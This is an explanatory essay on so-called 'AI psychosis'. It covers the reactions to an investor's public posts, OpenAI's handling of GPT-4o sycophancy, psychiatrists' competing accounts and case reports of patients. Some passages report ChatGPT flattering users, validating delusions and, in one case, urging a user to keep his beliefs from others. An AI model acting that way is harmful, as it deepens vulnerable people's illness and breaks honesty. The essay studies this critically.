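This is good advice for somebody who has made a mistake, but a psychotic person would need insight, the psychiatric term for awareness of being ill, to act on it, and psychosis tends to take insight away. Lewis's video had also already given him a reason to dismiss such advice. He had listed "whispered concern" among the places where he said the system lives, so he could easily have seen a stranger urging him to log off as part of that system.

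But people lose insight to different degrees, and some regain it. Brooks regained his after nearly a month, and his doubts continued even when ChatGPT's replies contradicted them. His case also shows that users have to learn what a chatbot is from another source.

*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* argues that telling people a chatbot is "just statistics" does harm. In at least three cases known to the writer, users who had first believed the model was essentially mindless were shaken all the more by its apparent emotions. The essay proposes telling users that chatbots readily simulate feelings, glitches and mystical messages, and showing a warning when such text appears in a chat. Such a warning could reach people while they still had some doubt, but by July 2025 it would probably have been too late for Lewis, who had already called the matter settled.

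Burgess had also asked Lewis's friends to contact him directly, which they could do even if Lewis saw nothing wrong.

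## The view that ChatGPT can break even successful people and its maker is to blame

Howard and Burgess thought ChatGPT had worked normally and that Lewis had misread it. Other people in the industry found that normal behavior alarming. They took Lewis's posts as a warning about the product, and some blamed OpenAI.

### The alarmed posts

Max Spero called the case "an important event" and described Lewis as the first "well-respected and high achieving" victim of "AI-induced psychosis". He added that ChatGPT's memory seemed to be sustaining the hallucination. His post received more than 234,000 views in five days, according to Know Your Meme, about four times as many as Allred's correction.

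Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He wrote that Lewis had been "eaten by ChatGPT", and that this was "not good news about which sort of humans ChatGPT can eat". He granted that Lewis was surely "atypically susceptible for a $2 billion fund manager" and called the case only "a small iota of bad news" about the chatbot's power. But he thought it contradicted a convenient story that the victims are all "sufficiently low-status that AI companies should be allowed to break them".

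Jackson Doherty, a software engineer at TipLink, asked Sam Altman to "fix your model to stop driving people insane". Wilson Hobbs, founding engineer at the tax startup Rivet, told readers to imagine the thousands of people without Lewis's profile "whose thought loops are being reinforced". He wrote that people had taken their own lives because of ChatGPT and that nobody, "especially not OpenAI", wanted to take this to its logical conclusion. He argued that too many people needed falsehoods to be true so they could raise more money "before the music stops".

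Wilkins collected most of these remarks in his second article. They are short posts written in the heat of the moment, and their writers skipped steps in their reasoning. With those steps filled in, the writers make two arguments, one about how dangerous ChatGPT is and one about who is responsible.

### From one investor to everybody else

The argument about danger goes roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT made Lewis psychotic.
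2. Lewis is wealthy, accomplished and respected, and such people are much harder to make psychotic than most.
3. A chatbot that can do this to someone so resistant can do it to a great many other people.
4. ChatGPT is therefore dangerous to far more people than the earlier cases suggested.

Spero comes closest to holding this view in full. Its first premise is unproven, since no diagnosis of Lewis is public and he dates his experience to years before ChatGPT existed. The psychiatrist Matthew Williams was more careful, writing in a post quoted by Garbage Day that this "may be the first high-profile case" of psychosis associated with AI. "High-profile" refers to the publicity around the case and implies nothing about how resistant Lewis was to psychosis.

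The second premise can be roughly checked. Mental Health Today's *‘Middle England’ at lowest risk of developing psychosis, research suggests* describes a study of East Anglia, in eastern England, which found 687 people aged 16 to 35 with a first psychotic episode over three and a half years. About 3 in 10,000 people developed a psychosis each year. People in more urban and deprived communities were 40 to 100 per cent more likely to do so than those in the most rural and wealthy ones. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* (Richardson, Hameed and colleagues, 2017) found that rates also varied significantly between rural neighborhoods.

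Prosperity is associated with a lower risk, but it comes nowhere near making people immune. These figures compare places and mostly cover young people, so they are a rough guide to how personal wealth affects an established investor's risk. It is also unclear which part of being successful would protect someone. If it is having people around who notice a change and say so, a rich person can lack that as easily as anyone. Spero himself asked in another post whether Lewis was "completely isolated from friends and family".

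Even if wealth halved the risk, a wealthy victim would be weak evidence about the chatbot. Compare two theories. In the first, ChatGPT can make anyone psychotic, rich or poor. In the second, it only tips over people who were already vulnerable, and they are half as common among the rich. Given equal numbers of rich and poor users, half of the victims would be rich under the first theory and a third under the second. Learning that a victim is rich therefore favors the first theory by a factor of 1.5. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should move to 60 per cent. (If only a few users are rich, the factor is closer to 2.)

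The real effect is probably smaller still, because Lewis was not chosen at random from the victims, and cases involving prominent people come to light first under either theory. Millions of people saw his posts, partly because he was a prominent investor in OpenAI. An unknown person with the same beliefs might have alarmed only their family.

Yudkowsky's "small iota" is therefore about right. His narrower claim is also easier to defend than Spero's, since a single genuine case is enough to refute the idea that success makes people immune. Outsiders can't confirm that Lewis was ill, so Anthony Tan is a better example. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan describes his own psychosis and says he should have known more about the psychological dangers of chatbots "than the average person" but did not. The June press reports had also included an accountant and a woman with degrees in psychology and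 social work, so anyone who read them closely would have known by July that the risk was not limited to ignorant or marginal people.

Yudkowsky also makes a moral point in his remark about status, and it doesn't depend on Lewis's case. Harming the victims would have been no more acceptable if they had all been poor and obscure.

### "They were about to break anyway"

He and his co-author Nate Soares developed this point in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, published in August 2025 on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They respond to the objection that the people in the reports were about to break down anyway and a chatbot merely happened to be there. They imagine a man called John, who agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad and that telling a pre-psychotic person they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. John then says such things to his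 pre-psychotic friends. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that he is behaving badly however vulnerable his friends were, and they would not want him to be given power. They think the same of ChatGPT, which can explain why feeding a delusion is wrong but does it anyway.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a victim's vulnerability excuses the product. By the site's estimate, nearly 200 million people were using ChatGPT every day, and a company with that many customers has to expect some to be vulnerable. But the comparison doesn't support the argument from Lewis, because John's friends are defined as pre-psychotic, so his story gives no reason to think that people who aren't vulnerable are in danger.

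Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that AI appears to have induced psychosis in people who were not heading for it, and point out that many of the people in press reports had no history of mental illness or known risk factors. Their argument for this is much weaker, because a press report that someone had no such history can't rule out an illness that was already developing. Chatbots also have so many users that some first episodes of psychosis would coincide with heavy use by chance.

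### From the business model to the maker

The second argument doesn't need a rich victim:

1. Investors reward AI companies for having many users who keep coming back.
2. People come back more to a chatbot that agrees with them.
3. OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable for that reason.
4. An agreeable chatbot can drive a vulnerable user into psychosis.
5. OpenAI is therefore responsible when this happens.

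Wilkins credits Hobbs with the point about engagement, but the remarks Wilkins quotes are about raising money and don't mention ChatGPT's design. Yudkowsky had made the point more directly a month before Lewis's posts, telling *The New York Times* that, to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user", in a passage that Longreads reproduces. Psychiatric Times (2025) put it most strongly, writing that maximizing engagement has been "the highest priority in all LLM programming".

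OpenAI cared about how many people used its products. Wilkins notes that Altman had said in April 2025 that "something like 10 percent of the world" used the company's systems. But its financial incentives didn't all favor addictive chat. ChatGPT's paid plans charged a flat monthly fee, so a subscriber who talked for sixteen hours a day paid no more than one who asked for a recipe, and cost more to serve. In October 2025 Yudkowsky himself told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies were not spending $500 billion on data centers for the sake of $20 subscriptions. "They're doing it to sell employers $2,000 a month subscriptions," he said, as quoted in HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025). An employer paying that much wants correct work, and flattery interferes with that. A huge number of users can still matter, since it helps a company raise money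 now for a business it hopes to build later. But the incentive to keep people chatting is less direct than it is for a social network that sells advertisements by the minute.

The third premise is the weakest. An incentive gives a company a possible motive, but the same design could have arisen for another reason. OpenAI gave one when it withdrew the GPT-4o update in spring 2025, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to Belshaw in *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*. OpenAI had an interest in calling the update a mistake, but its explanation is plausible because training on human approval can produce sycophancy even if nobody at the company wants it.

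*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* supports this view, even though it says the press coverage has "all the hallmarks of a moral panic". It calls sycophancy a structural problem with training on human approval. The company gets ratings soon after an answer, so advice that pleases a user today but drives away their friends in six months gets no penalty. This can happen without anyone planning it. But the explanation is closer to the engagement theory than it looks, because somebody at OpenAI chose to rely on immediate approval, and a company that wants users to return has good reasons to do so.

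OpenAI's behavior afterwards fits both accounts. On 25 April, the standing instructions that ChatGPT received with every conversation included "try to match the user's vibe". By 28 April, after complaints, OpenAI had changed that to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It could have made this change because it had never wanted ChatGPT to flatter users, or because it had wanted that until people started joking about it. Only internal documents or testimony could show which reason mattered most.

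The best reply is to give up the third premise, because people can be responsible for harm they never intended. Hobbs's post hints at this. "Do not anthropomorphize the lawnmower," he wrote, repeating an old programmers' joke about the software company Oracle and its founder. The joke is that a lawnmower will take your hand off without hating you. Instead of alleging a motive, a defender of the view can argue that OpenAI knew ChatGPT flattered people, could reduce the flattery, and kept the product running while the problem remained. By the end of April 2025, the company had publicly admitted the flattery. By the middle of June, several publications had connected it with delusions, and OpenAI was answering their questions.

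There is also evidence that OpenAI could reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy. When the company introduced its next main model, GPT-5, in August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent in tests designed to provoke them. This suggests that OpenAI could do at least part of what Doherty asked. The company also acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction, which supports the claim that pleasing users can conflict with being honest with them. The percentages don't show how many psychotic episodes the change prevented, if any. The fourth premise, that a chatbot's agreement can bring on psychosis, still needs clinical evidence, which this argument doesn't provide.

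### Whether the industry cared only about its own

Wilkins introduced the posts by accusing the technology industry and its backers of having "had little to say" about months of reported breakdowns until the trouble reached "one of their own". TBPN Digest's *AI-induced psychosis* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show dated 17 July, makes nearly the same point as a prediction, saying that the industry's urgency would shift once the victim was "someone investors know personally". Software wrote the summary, so the hosts may not have put it that way.

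There were exceptions. Yudkowsky had spoken to the *Times* in June, and *AI 121 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's widely read AI newsletter from the same month, listed ChatGPT "driving an increasing number of people crazy" among current problems. Before Lewis's posts, OpenAI had told Futurism that it had hired a full-time psychiatrist to help study ChatGPT's effects on users. None of this contradicts Wilkins's remark about investors, since Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are critics of the AI companies and OpenAI was responding to reporters.

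The silence was partly because most people in the spring reports were strangers, often anonymous, so an engineer who read about them had nobody to reply to. Lewis posted under his own name on the network where his colleagues spend their day, and he tagged OpenAI, so people who knew of him replied. Spero's post is harder to excuse, because he treats the victim's standing as the news. The accusation is least fair to Hobbs, who used the attention on Lewis to talk about people who were not well known.

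Some later work also examined ordinary users. That autumn, Steven Adler analyzed the case of Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter. Adler told Fortune (2025) that he had tried to imagine being someone who had never worked at an AI company, and that he was "really sympathetic" to a person who felt confused.

### Later views

Of the four, Yudkowsky has left the clearest record of his later views, and his emphasis changed within weeks. In June he had described a corporation that sees a person's collapse as growth. By August he and Soares were writing that no developer had intended the behavior, and that they worried about how long it continued while companies tried to stop it. They expected the companies to mostly solve the visible problem eventually, but doubted that this would fix its cause. Their account makes the behavior hard to explain by greed alone, though carelessness could still have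 played a part. It also differs somewhat from the view of Doherty, who assumed that Altman could fix the model if he chose to.

Investors disagreed about the danger. On 15 August Jason Calacanis suggested on *All-In*, another podcast he co-hosts, that Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, might need a "health check" because "smart people can get involved with these AI". Kalanick had told the show in July that he was close to breakthroughs in quantum physics with chatbots' help. Nothing in Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’* suggests that he was ill, and high hopes for a physics project are very different from a delusion. Calacanis's co-host David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, rejected the concept of AI psychosis as a moral panic like the earlier one over social media.

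People have since come to use the term "AI psychosis" even more loosely. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he was in a "state of psychosis" over what AI agents could now do (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*). He meant that he was working obsessively with programs that write software. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) found a growing number of developers with similar complaints and compared the condition to addiction. A count of successful people with "AI psychosis" has to exclude remarks like these.

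## The view that the chatbot is a symptom or an amplifier of illness

The case against OpenAI depends on the premise that an agreeable chatbot can drive a vulnerable user into psychosis. Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the UCSF case report, isn't sure that this happens. Sarma is a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist who founded UCSF's AI in Mental Health Research Group. Ariel Bleicher interviewed him for *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* in the Fall 2026 issue of UCSF Magazine. The article answers its title question with "Probably not".

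### What Sarma thinks may be happening

Sarma dislikes the term "AI psychosis" because it implies that AI directly causes psychosis, "which may not be true". He offers two other explanations.

One view is that heavy chatbot use is a symptom of illness. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Similarly, some people at the start of a psychotic episode may use chatbots more and be more likely to tell them about their delusions. If that were the whole story, the transcripts that alarmed reporters would only be a record of the illness, and the episode would have come at the same time and been just as bad without ChatGPT.

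The other explanation, Sarma says, is that perhaps these people would have had an episode anyway, but using a chatbot made it worse or brought it on earlier. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure".

That is more tentative than the magazine's "Probably not", and it answers a narrower question, since Sarma calls psychosis unlikely only in a person with no vulnerability at all. In an earlier interview with López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, he listed such a case as one of at least three theoretical possibilities and described the whole problem as "chicken and egg".

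Few people would meet López González's condition of having no risk factors. The woman in his team's case report had no history of psychosis, but he lists three risk factors: she had lost sleep, took a prescribed stimulant and was prone to magical thinking. Sleep loss alone would rule out many university students during exams. Even if chatbots could trigger psychosis only in people with some risk factor, a great many people would be susceptible.

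### Vulnerable people who might have stayed well

Sarma's exacerbation explanation is about people who were going to fall ill anyway, and his caveat is about people with no vulnerability. Many people are in neither group because they are vulnerable but might never have had an episode.

This group could be large. According to Ragy Girgis's figures, more than half of people whose twin has schizophrenia never develop it. Finding a risk factor in a patient's history therefore doesn't show that the episode would have happened anyway. The Michigan psychiatrist Stephan Taylor's idea that the chatbot might be a trigger applies to this group.

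Doctors can seldom tell afterwards which group a patient belonged to, least of all in a first episode. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of the cases in a records study at one large medical center were first-episode patients. They had no earlier episodes from which a doctor could guess how they would have fared without the chatbot.

### Showers and sleepless nights

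The shower comparison implies that the patient would still have become manic if somebody had turned off the water. Nobody can rerun an episode without the chatbot, but epidemiologists have dealt with similar problems.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a dispute over why women who took replacement estrogen had more cancer of the womb lining. Two researchers proposed that estrogen only led doctors to find the cancer, because it caused bleeding that sent women to a doctor. The link would then be strongest in women who had just started treatment, whereas if estrogen caused the cancer, risk would grow with longer use. The link was about as strong in long-term users as in short-term ones, which ruled out the detection theory for all but a small fraction of the later cases.

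A comparable test for chatbots would look at the timing of use. If heavy use is only a symptom, it should climb shortly before the other signs appear, and people who have chatted steadily for hours a day for a year should be at no special risk. If chatbots contribute to the illness, risk should grow with months of heavy use. The test would be imperfect because some psychoses develop slowly, so heavy use that is only a symptom could also build up over months. Sarma's group and colleagues at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories, which may supply this timeline.

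Chatbot use could also be both a symptom and an amplifier in the same person. Sleeplessness is a better example of this than showers, which may be misleading because they do little to mania. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less, and losing sleep makes mania worse. Someone who starts talking to ChatGPT at three in the morning because an episode has begun may still be awake at six because ChatGPT keeps answering. The woman in the UCSF case report had gone several days without sleep while using a chatbot heavily.

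John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specializes in psychosis, read the news stories and expected to see many such patients in his clinic, but he says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that they never came. This fits the symptom explanation, in which the same people fall ill as before and only what they do while ill changes, but it also fits exacerbation. Suppose a region has 100 first episodes a year and chatbots bring every one of them forward by six months. That adds 50 cases once, and then the rate returns to 100. If people take up chatbots gradually over five years, clinics see 110 cases a year instead of 100 during those years, and a single psychiatrist would hardly notice. The real effect would be even smaller, because many patients don't use chatbots much.

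### Folie à deux

In July 2025, in the week after Lewis's posts, Cyril Zakka, a medical doctor at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that recent case reports described people whose episodes and beliefs a language model had "amplified". In the post, which Wilkins quotes, he said this reminded him of *folie à deux*, "madness of two", in which a person forms a delusion during a psychotic episode and imposes it on someone else. Zakka, who noted that he is not a psychiatrist by training, likened the chatbot to the second person, "the induced non-dominant person", who reflects the beliefs back.

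The idea of folie à deux dates from 1877. Two earlier editions of the American diagnostic handbook listed it as a separate disorder, but DSM-5 puts it in a residual category of the schizophrenia spectrum, according to *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*. Joseph Pierre of UCSF describes a typical case from his training in a Psychology Today column, *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause “Digital Folie à Deux”* (2026). A hospital admitted a woman and her ten-year-old son, who both had paranoid delusions. The mother had schizophrenia and justified her beliefs by her inner experiences. The boy, who had no other real symptoms of mental illness and few social contacts besides her, simply believed what she had told him.

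People with delusions are usually alone in believing them. The comparison explains how an agreeable chatbot can add to an illness that began without it, by agreeing with the person at any hour and in fluent prose. This explanation also fits the order of events in Lewis's own account.

The comparison with folie à deux fails because a chatbot holds no beliefs. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* gives three proposed criteria for the condition. The two people's delusions must be very similar, each must accept the other's, and the two must be closely associated. Months of conversation about a sealed pattern could nominally meet the first and third criteria, but not the second, because ChatGPT doesn't accept any delusion. It can generate text that confirms one user's conspiracy theory and, a moment later, text that confirms another user's incompatible one. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány,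 Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) uses words such as "belief" and "delusion" for chatbots only as shorthand for their capacity to play the role of someone who has beliefs.

In a shared delusion, Zakka wrote, the second person's beliefs often subside after separation from the first, and separation has long been the standard treatment. But in his version the chatbot is the second person. Separation would stop ChatGPT from repeating the delusion, as would starting a new conversation with its memory switched off, but the human would still have it. So if Zakka assigned the roles correctly, telling someone to step away from the chatbot might stop a delusion from growing but wouldn't remove it.

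Separation doesn't work as reliably between humans as Zakka suggests, either. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone et al., 2006) reviewed cases published from 1993 to 2005 and found that separating the two people was not enough in many of them. The second person, whom textbooks describe as merely impressionable, could be very vulnerable to mental illness or already ill.

### Who leads whom

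Pierre doubts that the roles are so clear. In the traditional syndrome, the delusion usually passes from the ill person to the impressionable one. Pierre has read chat logs from people who became delusional, and he thinks the user and the chatbot build the delusion together. The chatbot validates what the user writes and adds similar material, while the user keeps the conversation going for hours and pushes back when the chatbot tries to discourage a fanciful idea.

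The published cases differ in who supplied the belief. Lewis, by his own account, supplied it himself. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, asked a question about pi, and ChatGPT told him he was making a discovery. If anyone was the impressionable second person in that exchange, it was Brooks, and he recovered his judgement once he began to doubt what ChatGPT was telling him.

Dohnány and colleagues call the two-way process "bidirectional belief amplification" and tested it in a simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, played an office worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. They varied how paranoid the worker was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns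 each, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The worker's messages had a somewhat stronger effect on the chatbot's (a regression coefficient of 0.45) than the chatbot's had on the worker's (0.37).

No human took part, so the second figure shows how a language model portrays an anxious office worker. The first is more informative because GPT-4o-mini is an actual chatbot, and its messages became more paranoid along with its user's. However, the researchers had told it to reinforce paranoia in some runs. The paper presents the simulation as a proof of concept and describes many parts of its proposal as speculative. Matthew Nour and Alastair Reid, who co-wrote it, have also seen similar dynamics in their British clinics among people with emerging psychosis or mania.

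The paper gives several reasons why illness would strengthen the loop. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence, so an approving reply may persuade them more. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also lonelier on average, which leads to longer chats and leaves fewer people around to tell them that an idea sounds wrong.

Weaker forms of this amplification probably occur in healthy people. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* opens with a woman, "Amanda", whose date had told her he couldn't commit to anything serious. She spent four months asking ChatGPT why he behaved as though he could. It told her he was probably putting up a false boundary and his true feelings were very serious. Amanda wasn't psychotic, but ChatGPT kept giving her reasons to hope.

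### Why making an illness worse counts as causing harm

The title of that article contrasts causing psychosis with making it worse, as does much of the public debate. Epidemiologists make a different distinction. Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a case of disease as something that came before it and without which the disease would have occurred later or not at all. Under this definition, a chatbot that brings an episode forward by a year is a cause of that episode, even if the episode was inevitable.

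Their definition doesn't directly cover an episode that would have happened at the same time anyway but was more severe because of the chatbot, though it does cover the consequences. If someone would have got through a milder episode at home but ended up in hospital because of the chatbot, the chatbot was a cause of the hospital stay. The table applies this reasoning to each possibility.

| The chatbot's role | What would have happened without it | Is it a cause? |
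| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | The same episode at the same time | No |
| Amplifier, episode comes sooner | The same episode, later | Yes |
| Amplifier, episode is worse | A milder episode | Yes, of the added harm |
| Catalyst in a vulnerable person | Possibly no episode | Yes, if there would have been none |
| Catalyst in a person with no vulnerability | No episode | Yes |

The chatbot is blameless only if the symptom explanation is right. The amplifier explanation doesn't support the conclusion that chatbots are harmless, since it means they can make an illness worse, and Sarma doesn't draw that conclusion.

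Part of the disagreement may come from some people talking about the underlying illness and others about a single episode of it. Bipolar disorder can be present for years before anyone notices it. A chatbot can't have caused a disorder that was there before the conversations began, but it could still have caused a later manic episode. A psychiatrist who says that AI doesn't cause the illness and a wife who says that ChatGPT did this to her husband could therefore both be right.

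A larger role for heredity doesn't necessarily mean a smaller one for chatbots, though people also tend to treat the two as rivals. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with made-up rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 people in each group, the yearly number of cases is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the rate in the last group would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75 per cent of its cases. Without drinking, the rate would fall to 4, so drinking accounts for 67 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many cases needed both causes, and removing either would have prevented them.

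Rothman and Greenland mention phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that many people consider purely genetic. Untreated, it can cause intellectual disability, but the right diet prevents this. Similarly, even if every patient with AI-associated psychosis had a strong inherited risk, changing the chatbot might still help.

This definition of a cause is broad enough to include a breakup that brings on an episode, so meeting it doesn't by itself justify regulation. It also leaves open how often chatbots amplify psychosis and by how much. Bringing an episode forward by two days does trivial harm, but bringing it forward from age 24 to 19 can keep someone from finishing a degree. Sarma estimates neither the frequency nor the size of this effect, and his uncertainty about whether chatbots amplify psychosis at all is still reasonable.

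### The same reassurance twenty times a day

Sarma has also heard of chatbot-related cases involving anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A colleague of his treats a woman who worries a lot about her health. When she describes an ache to ChatGPT, it replies that the ache sounds pretty normal and lists the more serious signs that should send her to a doctor. Sarma considers this answer appropriate, but the woman sends the same prompt 20 times a day and gets the same answer each time. He says that because nobody is there to recognize the pattern, the exchange becomes reinforcing and could make her anxiety worse.

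This case is in some ways more awkward for developers than the delusions. A more accurate model would have told Brooks fewer false things, but here every answer is sensible and the harm comes from the repetition. A husband would notice by the fourth time and say something. To do the same, a chatbot would have to track the woman's behavior across conversations, which raises privacy questions.

The case also shows a chatbot worsening an existing condition more clearly than most of the psychosis reports do, since nobody thinks ChatGPT caused the woman's anxiety. But this is only one patient, Sarma knows of her through a colleague, and he says only that the habit "could" make her worse.

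### The questionnaire

Sarma's group is developing a screening tool for problematic chatbot use, a questionnaire like the ones doctors hand out for depression or drinking. It starts from the warning signs psychiatrists use for problems that don't involve a substance, such as gambling disorder and internet gaming disorder (not yet an official diagnosis). It includes questions about whether people are honest with others about their chatbot use, whether it affects their work or school, and whether they have tried and failed to stop.

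The group has identified three further factors that may be specific to chatbots:

- **Functional dependence.** Are you no longer able to complete tasks without a chatbot?
- **Relational dependence.** Do you prefer chatting with it to spending time with family or friends? Do you feel that it understands you better than anyone else?
- **AI literacy.** How often do you believe AI over a human expert? Do you believe that the chatbot has genuine feelings or a consciousness of its own?

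Sarma says that none of these is necessarily a problem by itself, but that the combination may be concerning. This seems right, since Andrej Karpathy, who says he hasn't written a line of code in months, might well score high on functional dependence without being ill. The question about experts will get harder to score as chatbots improve, because a patient who believes the chatbot over a human expert will sometimes be correct.

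Sarma's tool is joining at least seven published instruments identified in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, each supported by only a few studies. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning, much like the signs Sarma borrows from gambling. Among the 1,040 Taiwanese adults in its first study, people with higher scores used ChatGPT for longer and were more depressed. Here too the direction of causation is unclear, since depression may lead people to the chatbot as easily as the chatbot makes them depressed.

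A questionnaire about overuse can also miss a delusion. Someone could become convinced of a conspiracy by using a chatbot for an hour a day, while working normally and telling everyone about it. The preprint of *Technological folie à deux* (2025) includes seven questions that are better suited to psychosis, for clinicians to ask in person. One is whether the chatbot has confirmed unusual experiences or beliefs that other people have questioned, and how this affected the patient's confidence in them. Another is whether the chatbot has ever told the patient to do anything, which psychiatrists also ask about voices. Patients can answer these questions without seeing their beliefs as false. Lewis's claim that GPT had recognized his pattern is close to a yes to the question about confirmation.

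### What doctors and patients can do

Sarma and Pierre told López González that health care providers should ask about chatbot use and that patients should bring it up themselves. "Talk to your physician about what you're talking about with AI," Sarma said. He knows patients sometimes worry about being judged but thinks openness is safest. A JAMA Psychiatry paper covered in Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) recommends that clinicians ask about AI use as they ask about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol. Shaddy Saba of New York University stresses that asking doesn't imply AI use is good or bad.

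A doctor can use the answer whichever explanation is right. If heavy use is a symptom, a sudden increase is an early warning, and taking away the phone would do little for the illness. If it is an amplifier, cutting down should be part of treatment, like getting more sleep. Dohnány and colleagues also want clinicians to teach patients to think of a chatbot as a role-playing system, not a person.

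Asking works best for people already in care, and it will miss many people in a first episode, who often reach a doctor late. Sarma's patient with bipolar disorder is easier to help, because a person who has learned that extra showers are a warning sign can add late-night chatbot sessions to the list and ask relatives to watch for them.

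## Whether the chatbot starts the illness or only worsens it

Less than a year before UCSF Magazine printed its "Probably not", Sarma and three colleagues published a case that at first seems to contradict that answer. A young woman with no history of psychosis began using ChatGPT and was soon in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital copy of himself.

### Ms. A

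Ms. A, as Pierre and colleagues call her, was 26 and worked in medicine. She had been diagnosed with depression, generalized anxiety and ADHD, for which she took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the team mentions no psychosis in the family. She had never used a chatbot, but she had worked with language models and understood them well. Her case is some evidence against the engineers' theory that people like Lewis simply don't know how the software works.

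She started using GPT-4o after being on call had left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". Some of her requests were ordinary, but in others she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself that she was supposed to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him, giving it more and more details and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

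ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

A hospital admitted her several hours later. She was agitated, spoke fast, jumped between ideas and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. The doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics, and she improved on the third, cariprazine. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days. Her diagnosis was unspecified psychosis, though bipolar disorder remained possible.

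Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both of her earlier medicines. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for therapy and for long conversations about whether a man liked her. ChatGPT had by then switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother and also thought that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine.

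Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction sometimes check whether the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. Ms. A's relapse resembles such a test, but nearly all the possible causes returned at the same time.

| | First episode | Second episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost sleep | Yes | Yes |
| Stimulant and antidepressant | Yes | Yes, restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Stopped |
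| Heavy use of ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT encouraged the delusion | Yes | Largely not |

Pierre and colleagues count the last row as evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. It shows that Ms. A could become psychotic without much encouragement from ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about the first episode, because a person who has recently been psychotic and has stopped her medication probably relapses more easily. The team concluded from her chat logs that ChatGPT had played a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions of the first episode, unlike a television that a patient believes is talking about her. However, the idea of a hidden digital brother appears in her own questions, and she was already badly short of sleep when she asked them.

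According to López González, the team thinks the case shows that people with no history of psychosis can have delusions while immersed in a chatbot. This is compatible with Sarma's later statement that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability, because Ms. A had risk factors even though she had never been psychotic. The team also words its claim carefully, writing that new psychosis can emerge "in the setting of" heavy chatbot use, which is a claim about timing.

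### A patient with fewer risk factors

Østergaard thinks Ms. A's case was probably a worsening of existing illness. In August 2026 he and another patient's psychiatrist published what they consider a clearer case of delusions that began with a chatbot. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* describes a Danish man in his twenties with a close family, a girlfriend and friends. Neither he nor his relatives had any history of mental illness, he took no drugs, and a physical examination and blood tests found nothing wrong.

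He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he said later. He began writing to it much more. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, called "the Herd" in his chats with ChatGPT, and that he could protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies encouraged these ideas, connected them to news events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. After he contacted several politicians, his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department.

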